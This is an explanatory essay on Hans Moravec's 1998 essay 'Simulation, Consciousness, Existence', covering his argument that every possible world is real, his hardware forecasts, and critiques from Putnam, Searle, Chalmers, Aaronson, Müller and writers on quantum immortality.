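# Hans Moravec's "Simulation, Consciousness, Existence" (1998)

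## What is the essay, and what kind of forecast is it?

*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) is a philosophical essay by Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist. According to his curriculum vitae, he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980 to 2005, where he worked mainly on how a moving robot can map its surroundings. General readers know him better for two books on the future of machine intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (published in November 1998, though often cited as 1999). "Mind children" is his name for the intelligent machines that he expects to succeed humanity.

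Moravec starts by supposing that a person who lives inside a computer program is conscious. In his view, only an interpretation, a way of reading the machine's states as the states of a world, connects this person's experience to the computer. He then argues that any process supports such an interpretation, and concludes that every possible world is as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us. In the rest of the essay, he uses this conclusion to explain why we find ourselves in an orderly universe. He also speculates about how superintelligent successors could use the conclusion and what happens to consciousness at death.

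Anyone who thinks that we are simulated believes that our world depends on a computer in a more basic world. In this essay, Moravec tries to account for our world without that computer. He does not argue here that we are probably living in a computer simulation, though readers often credit the essay with that claim. He had made the claim earlier, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known argument on the same subject in 2003.

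### The basic concepts

A *simulation* here is a process whose states we can read as the successive states of some world. In weather forecasting, for example, one program turns numbers into other numbers, and a separate program turns those into pictures of moving clouds. The first program runs the same way whether or not anyone starts the second.

The second program supplies an *interpretation*, a mapping from the states of a process to the states or views of a world. Moravec also calls it a decoding, like using a key to turn apparent gibberish into a readable message. In practice a useful interpretation is a short, fast program, but a *lookup table* can do the same job without calculation by listing the output for every possible state. A tourist's phrase book is a small lookup table, where the tourist looks up a sentence that a speaker of the language would compose. Moravec's "playbook"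 is also a lookup table, and much of his argument depends on letting it be any size, even far larger than anyone could build.

*Substrate-independence* is the view that a mind can run on any material with the right computational structure. Two people can start a game of chess on a wooden board and finish it on a phone, because the game consists of positions and rules. Moravec does not use the term in the essay, but he thinks minds are like this. He starts with a living brain in a vat, its nerves wired to a simulated body. Functionally equivalent simulations then replace the brain's parts as they fail, until the person survives only as a program. The program might run quickly or slowly, on chips or as marks on a tape, with its numbers in binary or in Roman numerals, and the person inside could not tell.

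This argument is thin, since anyone who doubts that a program can be conscious will also doubt it at the last replacement. Moravec was more open about this in *Existence as Ascription* (1999), a short restatement that lists conscious computer minds as a premise. He supports the premise by saying that materialist accounts of how intelligence evolved give engineers a rough road map, and that it requires no mysterious extra ingredient. A second premise is that life in a rich virtual world can be as vivid as life in the physical one.

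A *possible world* is any world that someone could describe consistently, whether or not anything physical corresponds to it. Examples include a world in which you missed this morning's bus and a world with a slightly higher speed of light.

### The ten parts in order

1. "Simulation" opens with Descartes's demon, who feeds a victim false sensations, and moves through virtual reality to a simulated person in a simulated world. By the end of the part Moravec has said that anything can count as a simulation of any possible world.
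2. In "Consciousness" he suggests that human consciousness is mainly a story that the brain tells about itself, a by-product of evolution for social life. The story includes the interpretation that makes it a story.
3. "Existence" strips the computer away and turns to Plato's view of mathematical objects for an account of what is left. Moravec also answers several objections here and draws some alarming moral conclusions.
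4. "Universal Existence" applies the result to a rock, whose jostling atoms amount to a self-aware mind under the right playbook.
5. "Everything and Nothing" compares the set of all interpretations with a library of all possible books. Every story is in the library, yet the library as a whole contains no information.
6. "Universal Appreciation" asks who could interpret an entire universe into meaning. Moravec reports an answer from the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler: intelligence that fills a collapsing universe could, before the end, think without limit and recall the whole past.
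7. "Uncommon Sense" is an account of the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, a theory that does not say at what point a spread of possibilities becomes one observed outcome.
8. "Many Worlds" presents Hugh Everett's proposal of 1957 that the possibilities never collapse into one. It goes on to work by Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle, from which Moravec takes the idea that our solid everyday world depends on how coarsely we observe it.
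9. In "Questioning Reality" he suggests that physical constants look fixed to us because we could not survive a change in them. Sturdier descendants might travel to worlds where they differ.
10. "Until Death Do Us Part" deals with why physical law holds us so firmly while we live. Moravec thinks that consciousness must continue in some world after death, declines to guess which, and closes with Hamlet's soliloquy.

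The first five parts make the argument. The physics in the seventh and eighth is an analogy for it. The forecast itself is mostly in the ninth part, with scattered sentences elsewhere.

### Versions of the text

An earlier version of *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* appeared in June 1996 in Telepolis, a German online magazine, in English and in German translation. It already includes the rock, the library, and a clock that simulates a complex world for anyone who reads it through a playbook. All three appear under the single heading "Existence", which Moravec later divided into three parts. He appears to have added the material on cosmology, quantum mechanics, travel between worlds and death in 1998.

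Most of Moravec's changes to the older passages are small. For example, the Mario Brothers, who illustrate how one video game can be interpreted in several ways, live in a two-dimensional world in 1996 and a three-dimensional one in 1998. One change is more substantive. In 1998 Moravec dropped the "almost" from his 1996 claim that "almost any sequence" of numbers could represent any simulation.

The longer text can reasonably be treated as "Mind Fire", the seventh and last chapter of Moravec's book *Robot*, or as a draft a few edits away from it. Its part on cosmology mentions "this book". Jim Holt's (1998) review of *Robot*, *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, quotes the book's sentence that the soul lies in abstract relationships and not in "the mechanics of how they are encoded". The 1998 essay has the same wording, while the Telepolis version has "the mechanics of the coding". Holt also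 quotes a remark that anything can be interpreted as having "consciousness and intelligence", a phrase Moravec added after 1996. In July 1999 Moravec summarised chapter 7 for a mailing list under the heading *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*. His summary covered the library, the preference for simple worlds and the survival of consciousness, all of which are in the essay.

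The essay is chapter 7 of a book, so anyone who reads it alone misses the six chapters before it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec describes how robots match human intelligence, support a retired humanity for a while, and then spread into space and turn into "increasingly pure thinking stuff". He takes all of this as given in the essay.

In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec calls chapter 7 his "first presentation" of the reasoning, but the core had already been in print for more than two years when the chapter was published. He adds that he had wanted to rewrite the chapter before publication but lacked the energy. He also traces the ideas to a decade of arguments in internet newsgroups, so they probably originated before 1996.

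### What it forecasts, and when

Much of the essay is a claim about what exists, not a forecast. If every possible world is real, each is real already, regardless of what happens later. The forecast is about what the mind children may do once they can rebuild themselves at the finest scale. They may detect working minds in the chemistry of plants or in interstellar clouds, and learn to steer among possible worlds.

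Moravec gives no date or probability for any of this. He comes closest to giving a date when he remarks that virtual reality will supply convincing illusions in the twenty-first century. He also proposes no test, and it is hard to see what one would look like, because on his account, if a traveller did reach a world with a higher speed of light, the friends left behind would see only a strange suicide.

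All of it presupposes superintelligent machines. Moravec did give dates for their first precondition, cheap and powerful hardware, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which he wrote for a new transhumanist journal at Nick Bostrom's invitation. He found a piece of the nervous system whose work computers could already do, measured how much computing that work takes, and scaled up to the whole brain.

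The piece he chose was the retina. By Moravec's estimate it processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and picks out edges and motion at every point. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. That gives

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. As a check he used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because nothing but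 the match result suggests the fraction.

Moravec then reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. An individual AI program in 1998 could use about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Even at the slower pace of the 1980s, those doublings would take about 26 years, until 2024. Moravec predicted suitable machines in the 2020s and home computers with 100 million MIPS "before 2030".

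Moravec expected intelligence to come later than the hardware. In the preface to *Robot*, dated May 1998, he expects thousand-dollar computers to have humanlike competence in forty years, around 2038, after four generations of robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. In 1978 he had thought that a crash programme might achieve humanlike competence in as little as ten years, and in 1988 he promised it in ten-thousand-dollar machines within forty. He admits in the preface that he has probably promised too much for the near future and too little for the distant one.

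The journal printed objections alongside Moravec's replies. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), doubted that hardware was holding AI back. He wrote that progress had followed computer speed in chess and speech recognition, but that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed short of computing power, and had chosen problems limited by knowledge instead. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power still determined the rate of progress.

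In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg disputed Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and inferred that the figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio than Moravec's would make the figure too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate from the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The true requirement could be well above or below 100 million MIPS.

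As of late 2026, the hardware forecast has held up well. A top home-computer graphics card from 2025, with a list price of about $2,000, performs roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. Those operations are not quite the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted, and the card reaches that speed only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces, but these differences are small for a forecast that spanned almost three decades and a 200,000-fold increase in computing power. The date of 2038 for humanlike competence no longer looks bold either, now that AI systems prove research-level theorems and write much of the world's new software.

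Moravec was wrong about the economics. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop "one ersatz-human" when humans were so plentiful, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. AI companies have since spent far more than that on their computers, and the strongest systems run in data centres, because a single trained model can serve millions of customers. Moravec anticipated part of this in the same paper, where he describes big computers "at the factory" that do the learning once, for copying into any number of robots. But he did not see that the copying would pay for the big computers.

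## Why does Moravec conclude that a simulated world needs no computer?

Moravec starts with a video-game headset and ends with a world that nothing runs. He spreads the argument over the first and third parts of the essay, and it comes to nine steps:

1. Virtual reality can feed a person's senses a world that is not there.
2. A brain in a vat can live in such a world full-time.
3. Simulated parts can replace the brain's own until the person is a program.
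4. The person and the surrounding world can then run as one closed program, with no screen, and the person still lives through everything that happens.
5. The choice of computer and encoding makes no difference to the person inside.
6. Some encodings are so indirect that only a huge lookup table could turn the machine's states into views of the world. They count too, because there is no obvious point at which a translation becomes too difficult to count.
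7. A big enough table can turn any series of states into any series of views. The ticks of a clock will do, given a playbook that lists what the world looks like at each tick.
8. The clock is superfluous, since anyone can read the playbook at any pace.
9. The playbook is superfluous too, since only outsiders use it, and the inhabitants never needed outsiders (step 4). The world therefore exists whether or not anything runs it.

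Steps 1 and 2 require only good engineering. Steps 3 to 5 apply ordinary substrate-independence, and most people who think a program could be conscious would accept them. Whatever encoding the computer uses, it still computes each state of the world from the previous one.

Step 6 drops that requirement, and the remaining steps follow quickly. Moravec defends it by comparing us to people who dismiss a foreign language as gibberish and will be unpleasantly surprised. But a dictionary of fixed size lets a learner understand new sentences and so learn something from the speaker. A playbook for a clock needs a new entry for every tick, and its owner can learn nothing more about the simulated world by looking at the clock.

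Step 9 also has a gap. Moravec can do without the playbook when a running program holds the world's structure, and without the program when the playbook holds it, but it does not follow that he can do without both. Someone with two copies of a house key can still get in after losing either one, but not after losing both.

In this last step, Moravec asks in what sense such a world can exist. He takes the Platonist position that every interpretation is a reality in its own right. Otherwise, he argues, an interpretation would have meaning only inside another interpretation that defines a containing world, and so on without end. A reader could instead answer that such a world does not exist and that step 6 was a mistake.

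### The mind as its own reader

In Moravec's account of consciousness, the people in a simulated world can act as its readers, so it doesn't need a reader outside it. If it did, the people in an unopened playbook would not exist.

Moravec suggests that our ancestors evolved ways to classify and communicate the moods and relations of other members of their tribe. With language they could tell stories about those moods and relations, and at some point the storyteller became one of the characters. He tentatively identifies consciousness with this running story, which is often inaccurate and leaves out most of the brain's processing. An outside observer sees a pattern of electrochemical events and can read it as a story only through a complex psychological interpretation. The story is compelling from the inside because that interpretation is part of it, so nobody outside has to confer consciousness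 on anyone.

In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec combines his two premises, about conscious computer minds and vivid virtual worlds, into four cases: a human in the physical world, a conscious AI controlling a robot, a human in virtual reality, and a conscious AI in a virtual world inside one computer. He thinks the last case gives philosophers something new because it is nearly free of hidden assumptions about human minds or physical reality. The AI has experiences inside the virtual world while an outside observer sees a device stepping through its states.

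He then imagines an experimenter who builds a translating box to talk with the AI in that computer, but dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, and nobody suspects that there is anyone in it. Later someone finds enough of the experimenter's notes to build a new box, and the AI tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI had been observing itself all along. He says that once we allow interpretations that nobody outside has found, we "open the door to all possible interpretations" that contain self-aware observers.

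The story is persuasive about the computer because the computer was running the right program throughout. Whoever builds the new box doesn't need to know what the AI has been doing, and learns about it from the AI. But anyone who built a box that got a life story out of a rock would have had to put the story into the box.

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, gives a shorter version of the argument. Among the abilities we attribute to people is the ability to make attributions, and anyone with that ability can attribute consciousness to themselves, whatever outsiders think. But attributing an ability to something does not give it the ability. A child can attribute the ability to walk to a doll, and the doll still can't walk. Nothing in a clock enforces a self-interpretation, whereas Moravec says in the essay that the connections of a brain's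 "storytelling neural machinery" do enforce one, which makes the attribution true of the brain.

### A counter with a reset button

A two-bit counter is enough to show what the playbook leaves out. It adds one at each tick, going from 00 to 01, 10 and 11, and then back to 00. Pressing its reset button sends it to 00 at the next tick. To "simulate" it, we take a clock that ticks from 0 to 3 and a playbook with four rows.

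| Clock tick | Playbook | Counter, no reset | Counter, reset pressed at tick 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 00 |

The clock and playbook match the counter as long as nobody presses the button. If someone presses it at tick 2, the counter goes to 00, but the playbook still lists 11.

We could repair the playbook by giving it a row for every possible history of the button. Over 100 ticks, with a press or no press at each, there are 2^100 histories, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that wrote a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to list them. The clock would supply only the time, because it ticks the same way whether or not anyone presses the button, so we would also need a record of the presses to pick out the right row. The table would then do what the counter does with one short rule.

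### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published much the same observation in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, but drew the opposite lesson from it. David Chalmers (1996) quotes and criticizes Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam takes an ordinary object, say a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. To make it implement an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, he groups together all the states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and calls them A, and he calls the rest B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton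 would. Since the same method works for any automaton of this kind, Putnam concludes that every ordinary open system implements them all.

The philosopher John Searle makes the same argument about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He says the wall is running the word processor WordStar because some pattern of molecular movement in it matches the program's structure, and that a big enough wall is running the brain's program too. Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until someone interprets it that way, so computation cannot be the physical fact that explains a mind.

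If a mind is whatever runs the right program, and everything runs every program, then a rock has a mind. Moravec accepts this conclusion, while Putnam and Searle reject the idea that running a program is enough for a mind. In his letter about Searle, Moravec complains that Putnam "turned his back on the whole logical chain", and adds that counterintuitive implications do not refute an idea. The interpretations that would reveal a rock's mind are too complex for us to carry out, so such minds cannot affect our everyday experience. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely finds the conclusion absurd, but it is not a reason to believe that rocks have minds.

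The philosopher Colin McGinn was one of those who found it absurd. In his January 1999 New York Times review of *Robot*, he called the last chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec (1999) quotes the phrase in his reply, *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, and says he is not surprised that McGinn had trouble with steps 2, 3 and 4 after rejecting step 1. McGinn had relied on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man holds an intelligent conversation in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Moravec replies that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes for each second of conversation, and that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper. This is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the playbook, because it locates the mind in an enormous amount of work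 that anyone reading a finished playbook skips.

### What Chalmers and Aaronson demand

Chalmers agrees that the right computation produces a mind but denies that everything runs every program. In his view, a system implements an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that never come up. Putnam's labels cover only the states that one rock actually passed through during one run. Under slightly different conditions, the rock might have entered states that have no label.

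However, Chalmers also proves that a reliable clock and a dial, meaning any part that stays where it is set, together implement every automaton that takes no input. This matters for Moravec because his closed world takes no input either. He could say that this world has no reset button, so the counter is irrelevant.

The requirement about parts is therefore more damaging. Chalmers proposes to describe a mind as many components, such as neurons, each with its own state and its own rule for responding to the others. A physical system implements this description only if it has a separate region for each component, and if these regions would affect one another correctly in any combination of states. A clock has no such regions. A system could meet this requirement trivially only if every component kept a full record of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length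 at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long. With as many components as a brain has, the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

Chalmers admits that such systems are logically possible and that his definition wrongly includes them. This might give Moravec some support, since he accepts anything mathematically possible, but a rock is still not such a system.

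The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers how a waterfall could be used to choose chess moves. A program would have to encode the position on the board as a state of the water at the top and decode a good move from the water at the bottom. Aaronson conjectures that any such program could play equally well without the waterfall, in about the same time and with about the same memory. He has no proof, though it is hard to see what the water could add. He argues more generally, from complexity theory, that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the program that translates between them is too weak to solve the problem alone.

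This provides the cutoff that Moravec says does not exist. The cutoff does not depend on how fast our computers are, because even a superintelligence could decode a clock into a world only by supplying the world itself. Aaronson applies the test to chess and is reluctant to say whether the size of a lookup table decides if it is sentient, so applying the test to consciousness extends his argument.

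### A person as a compressed script

Moravec anticipates the objection that we can poke a finger into a running simulation in a way that no book or film allows. He replies that books can be interactive too, citing old teaching texts that told a student who answered A to go to page 56. Mathematically, he says, any interactive mechanism, "even a robot or human", is a "compact encoding of a script" with a response to every possible history of inputs.

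The repaired playbook meets the demand for correct behaviour under other inputs, since a reset at tick 2 has its own row. It still lacks interacting parts, because the rows of a script do not act on one another. Aaronson could agree that the mechanism is compact, since he thinks the gap between one short rule and 10^30 rows is what we should look at.

Moravec applied the same idea to conversation. In the mailing-list post *Re: Implementation*, Hal Finney (1999) describes Moravec's view of the "Humongous Look Up Table", which contains a reply for every possible conversation history. One could build it by putting every possible conversation of up to 100 years to a conscious program and recording the replies. According to Finney, Moravec held that this table is as conscious as the program. He reasoned that the two are essentially the same thing, since the program determines the table and the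 table contains enough information to reconstruct the program. Finney was not convinced, because people keep secrets all their lives, and a sufficiently closemouthed program might likewise have thoughts that no conversation would reveal.

An example from Chalmers shows that Finney was right to doubt it. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another checks whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Both have the same lookup table, so nobody could tell from the table which machine it came from. If consciousness depends on the calculation, a lookup table may not preserve it.

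Moravec can appeal to Platonism and say that the rock never had to implement anything, because the mind exists as a set of abstract relationships. Chalmers's and Aaronson's arguments cannot refute this, since they are about physical systems. But then the computer, the clock and the rock only illustrate his conclusion without supporting it. Readers who are already Platonists about whole worlds could accept the conclusion before step 1, but the argument gives other readers no good reason to take step 6.

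### Does computation depend on an observer?

Chalmers's requirement has an awkward consequence. Suppose two counters have reset buttons, and we cut the wire from one of the buttons. If nobody presses either button, the counters go through the same states, yet only the intact one implements a counter with a reset. It is hard to believe that an unused wire could affect anyone's experience. More generally, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Chalmers mentions a version of the problem from the philosopher Tim Maudlin but leaves it for another occasion. Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), entirely rejects Chalmers's appeal to what might have happened. The problem helps Moravec somewhat, since it makes a mere replay of a mind harder to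 dismiss. But it does not justify treating the clock the same way, because the counter with the cut wire still has two bits that change, while the clock has them only in the playbook.

According to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial, and they usually respond to the triviality arguments by adding a constraint on implementation. It is less settled whether these constraints work. Mark Sprevak (2012), in *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation*, argues that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, one can map any neural network to any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this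 as a stronger form of Putnam's argument that survives even causal constraints.

The theorem does not extend to rocks, however, because it assumes that the network already gives the right output for every input in the task. Sutter and colleagues also found the maps very hard to learn, even though they knew the maps existed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but adds that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs outside the original task, and a playbook can't be used to predict anything beyond its own rows.

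Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) revives Searle's deeper objection in a new form. Lerchner argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". He holds that someone who already has experiences must first divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states, so running a program cannot be what produces experience. Moravec also thinks that computation depends on interpretation, but he allows the interpreter to be part of the computation being interpreted.

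*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner with the example of a single logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if we read high as 1, and OR if we read high as 0. The example is sound, but it shows much less freedom than Moravec needs. Even if we choose the labels separately for each wire, we can get only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, and none of the eight tests whether the inputs differ.

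Ma and Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that an observer chooses what to call a voltage, but the circuit determines whether that voltage opens the next gate. They agree with Lerchner that a single run can support many readings, but add that a real mechanism would have produced other runs under other conditions, and that these narrow down the possible readings. They do not claim that any particular system is conscious. If they are right, the running program of steps 3 to 5 is still a candidate for a mind, but the clock with its playbook is not.

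## If every possible world is real, why do we live in this one?

If every possible world is real, then the sun rises as usual tomorrow in one world and rises green in another. The two worlds are identical until then, and someone with your memories lives in each. Nothing you see tomorrow could count against the theory, because every possible outcome happens in some world. If we also assume that every world is equally likely, we should expect the world around us to dissolve within the next second, because far more chaotic futures than orderly ones can follow the present moment.

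### A library with no information in it

Moravec compares the set of all worlds to a library of all possible books in alphabetical order. Its stacks are labeled A to Z, plus a few for punctuation, and each stack forks endlessly into further stacks with the same labels. Each fork holds a book whose text is the string of labels leading to it. To find *Hamlet*, a reader must choose each of its letters in order, which takes as much effort as typing the play.

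A phrase of under a hundred characters can describe the whole library, but specifying a single book takes far more. Each character is one of 32 symbols and takes 5 bits to specify, so a book of 500,000 characters has an address of 2.5 million bits, which is the full text of the book itself. A book carries information because it excludes every other text, so the library, which contains them all, carries no information.

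In the same way, the claim that all worlds exist is short but contains no information about ours. Moravec adds that characters in some of the books can appreciate their own existence because they interpret their story in a consistent way. He thinks this is probably why we find ourselves in an orderly universe. But a character can live a consistent life up to page 200 of a book that turns to gibberish on page 201, and the library has many more books like that than books that stay coherent to the end.

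### Why the simplest worlds should be the likeliest

In the last part of the essay, Moravec proposes that we exist in many worlds but are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest of them. He compares this to how we are more likely to come across the number 5 in daily life than 53783425456, because many more digits have to occur together to produce the larger number.

The essay gives no formula, but description length can make the idea precise. In binary, 5 is 101, which takes 3 bits, while 53783425456 takes 36. A fair coin has a chance of 2^-3 of producing a particular string of 3 bits, and 2^-36 for a particular string of 36. If we give every description a weight of 2^-(length in bits), the ratio is

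2^-3 ÷ 2^-36 = 2^33, or about 8.6 billion in favour of 5.

This figure depends on the language. Plain binary doesn't mark where one number ends and the next begins. A standard fix is to put one zero in front of the number for each digit after the first, so 5 becomes 00101 and takes 5 bits. 53783425456 then takes 71 bits, and the ratio rises to 2^66, about 74 billion billion. In a language with a special one-bit word for 53783425456, that number would take fewer bits than 5.

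The choice of measure matters even more. Only four numbers have exactly 3 binary digits (4 to 7), while about 34 billion have exactly 36. If numbers are written in plain binary and each is weighted by 2^-length, both groups have a total weight of one half. Any particular complicated world would then be improbable, but we should still expect to live in some complicated world. The code with the extra zeros solves this problem because it makes the total weight of the 36-digit numbers 8.6 billion times smaller than that of the four 3-digit numbers. Moravec needs a measure of this kind but never specifies one.

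A world with simple laws can still be enormous. In a July 1999 summary sent to the everything-list, a mailing list whose central position was that all universes exist, Moravec suggests that a very simple set of laws made us by Darwinian evolution and produced the rest of the visible universe "as a side effect". Extra galaxies add nothing to the laws if the same short equation produces them. This improves on his other explanation, that physical constants look fixed to us because our biochemistry would fail if they varied. We would easily survive a change in the laws of a distant galaxy, so that explanation gives no reason for its laws to match ours. The simplicity rule gives one, because an exception would make the laws longer.

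Moravec also says in the summary that we follow the path that needs the fewest coincidences to keep our consciousness going. Each of us has trillions of cells that depend on the present laws of physics, so the simplest way for us to continue is for those laws to hold. He therefore expects the sun to rise as usual.

But if only the length of a world's description counted, the library would be the simplest world, and we should expect to be characters in a mostly meaningless book. The rule must also count the bits needed to locate us within a world. Moravec counts the information needed "to explain us", which may include these bits, but he does not say so. He also doesn't explain why we should be more likely to find ourselves in a simpler world. If coin tosses generated the descriptions, a given short one would come up more often than a given long one, but in his picture all the worlds already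 exist and no random process produces them. Even if every world is equally real, it doesn't follow that some are likelier than others, so the preference for simple worlds is a separate premise.

### Müller's formal theory

Others reached similar views in the late 1990s. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in 1997 that one short program could compute every computable universe, though his account keeps the computer that Moravec discards. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a theory in 1998 that needs no computer. It rests on the single postulate that all structures that exist mathematically also exist physically, according to Heinrich's *The Relativity of Existence* (2018).

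The physicist Markus Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, turns a preference for simplicity into an explicit law. He postulates that everything about an agent at a given moment lies in its "self state", an abstract pattern such as the pattern of connections in a brain. If two identical copies of your brain exist in different places, you are the pattern they share, and it makes no sense to ask which copy you are. He also postulates that each self state is followed by another at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. Induction normally means predicting the future from regularities in the past, but Müller uses it to say what will actually happen to an agent.

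In his simplest version, the "bit model", a self state is a string of 0s and 1s that grows one bit at a time. To find the chance that the next bit is 1, he imagines feeding random bits to a universal computer, which can run any program, and keeps only the cases in which its output starts with the string so far. The chance is the share of those cases in which a 1 comes next. Short programs dominate because random input is more likely to contain them. After n 1s in a row, the chance of a 0 is typically on the order of 1/n.

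Müller derives stable laws from this. Suppose a computer could simulate some world, and the shortest program that generates what the agent would observe there is K bits long. This program has to specify the agent's place in the world as well as the laws. With a probability of at least 2^-K, the agent's chances will converge on those given by that world's laws. The agent can then treat itself as living in that world, and the regularities it has seen will tend to persist. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That could easily reverse which of 5 and 53783425456 has the shorter description, but it matters less as the data grow.

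Moravec thinks that we are in many worlds at once. Müller thinks that we are fundamentally in none, and that an external world is a very good approximate description of what happens to us. Moravec makes existence depend on consciousness, which plays no basic role in Müller's theory. Müller is also more open about his assumptions. He postulates induction as a law of nature, so his derivation that regularities continue can't persuade a reader who doubts the postulate. Still, he derives simple laws without assuming any particular ones. He regards the bit model as preliminary because its self states can never forget anything. He has also yet to show that a theory of this kind reproduces the distinctive predictions of quantum mechanics.

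### Does consciousness continue after death?

Moravec applies the simplicity rule to death. As the brain fails, explaining continued consciousness by the brain's operation requires more and more coincidences, until an explanation involving some other world is simpler. Physical law might loosen just enough to keep us conscious, or we might wake in a new body or in a dreamlike world where psychological rules replace physical ones. Superintelligent successors might also reconstitute us in their own minds. Moravec does not claim to know which will happen, but he is sure that consciousness continues, because "we will always find ourselves in worlds where we exist".

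The quoted sentence is true, but we can't tell from it what to expect. Every patient who wakes up after an operation finds that they survived it, whether the risk of death was one in a million or nine in ten.

Philosophers have debated the same inference in many-worlds quantum mechanics, under the name *quantum immortality*. Suppose a quantum measurement decides, with even odds, whether a gun kills an experimenter. On the many-worlds view, both outcomes happen in different branches, and the experimenter survives in only one. According to the argument, the experimenter should therefore expect to survive, however often the experiment is repeated. The argument extends to all causes of death, because every danger leaves a survivor in some branch. Moravec had described a version of the experiment in *Mind Children*.

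The philosopher David Lewis accepted the inference for anyone who believes in many worlds. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he had thought so since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transport its customers but really duplicated them and killed the originals. In a lecture published in 2004, he discussed Schrödinger's cat, which is shut in a box with a quantum device that may release poison. He argued that the cat should expect to live, because there is no experience of being dead.

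This worried Lewis, because a survivor need not be healthy. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) describes his worry as an eternity of being crippled, lonely and deathly ill. Moravec's rule raises the same worry. If physical law loosens only enough to keep a dying person conscious, the simplest continuation may leave that person conscious but still dying.

Other philosophers reject the inference. David Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, objects to what he calls "premature renormalization", which is being certain of survival before climbing into the box because anyone who climbs out can be certain of having survived. Someone about to climb in faces one branch with a survivor and one with a corpse, and should give each a probability of 50%.

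Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, explains the mistake by separating probability from *measure*, the total amount of consciousness that has a given experience. For people alive after the experiment,

probability of an outcome = measure of seeing that outcome ÷ total measure.

A death in one branch reduces the total measure, so the survivors' probabilities still add up to 100%, but the survivors' measure does not grow to make up the loss. After ten rounds at even odds, their measure is 1/1,024 of what the experimenter started with. Mallah imagines a gun that wounds its victims, who then take several minutes to die. During those minutes the experiment is plainly a disaster, and the survivors gain nothing when the others die. An instant death would leave the survivors in the same condition.

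The same argument counts against Moravec, because his worlds have weights too. Each extra bit of coincidence halves a world's weight. If it takes 100 extra bits to keep you conscious after your brain stops, the worlds where that happens have about 2^-100 times the weight of the world where you die. Moravec ignores the world where you die and reasons as if the remaining worlds were the only ones.

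Papineau allows one exception. If a branch exists only because a mind experiences it, there is no branch in which you die unobserved, so you would have no reason to fear one. This exception doesn't apply to Moravec's view, even though he holds that a world is only as real as its conscious observers think it is. The people at your funeral are conscious observers, so the world where you die is still real on his account.

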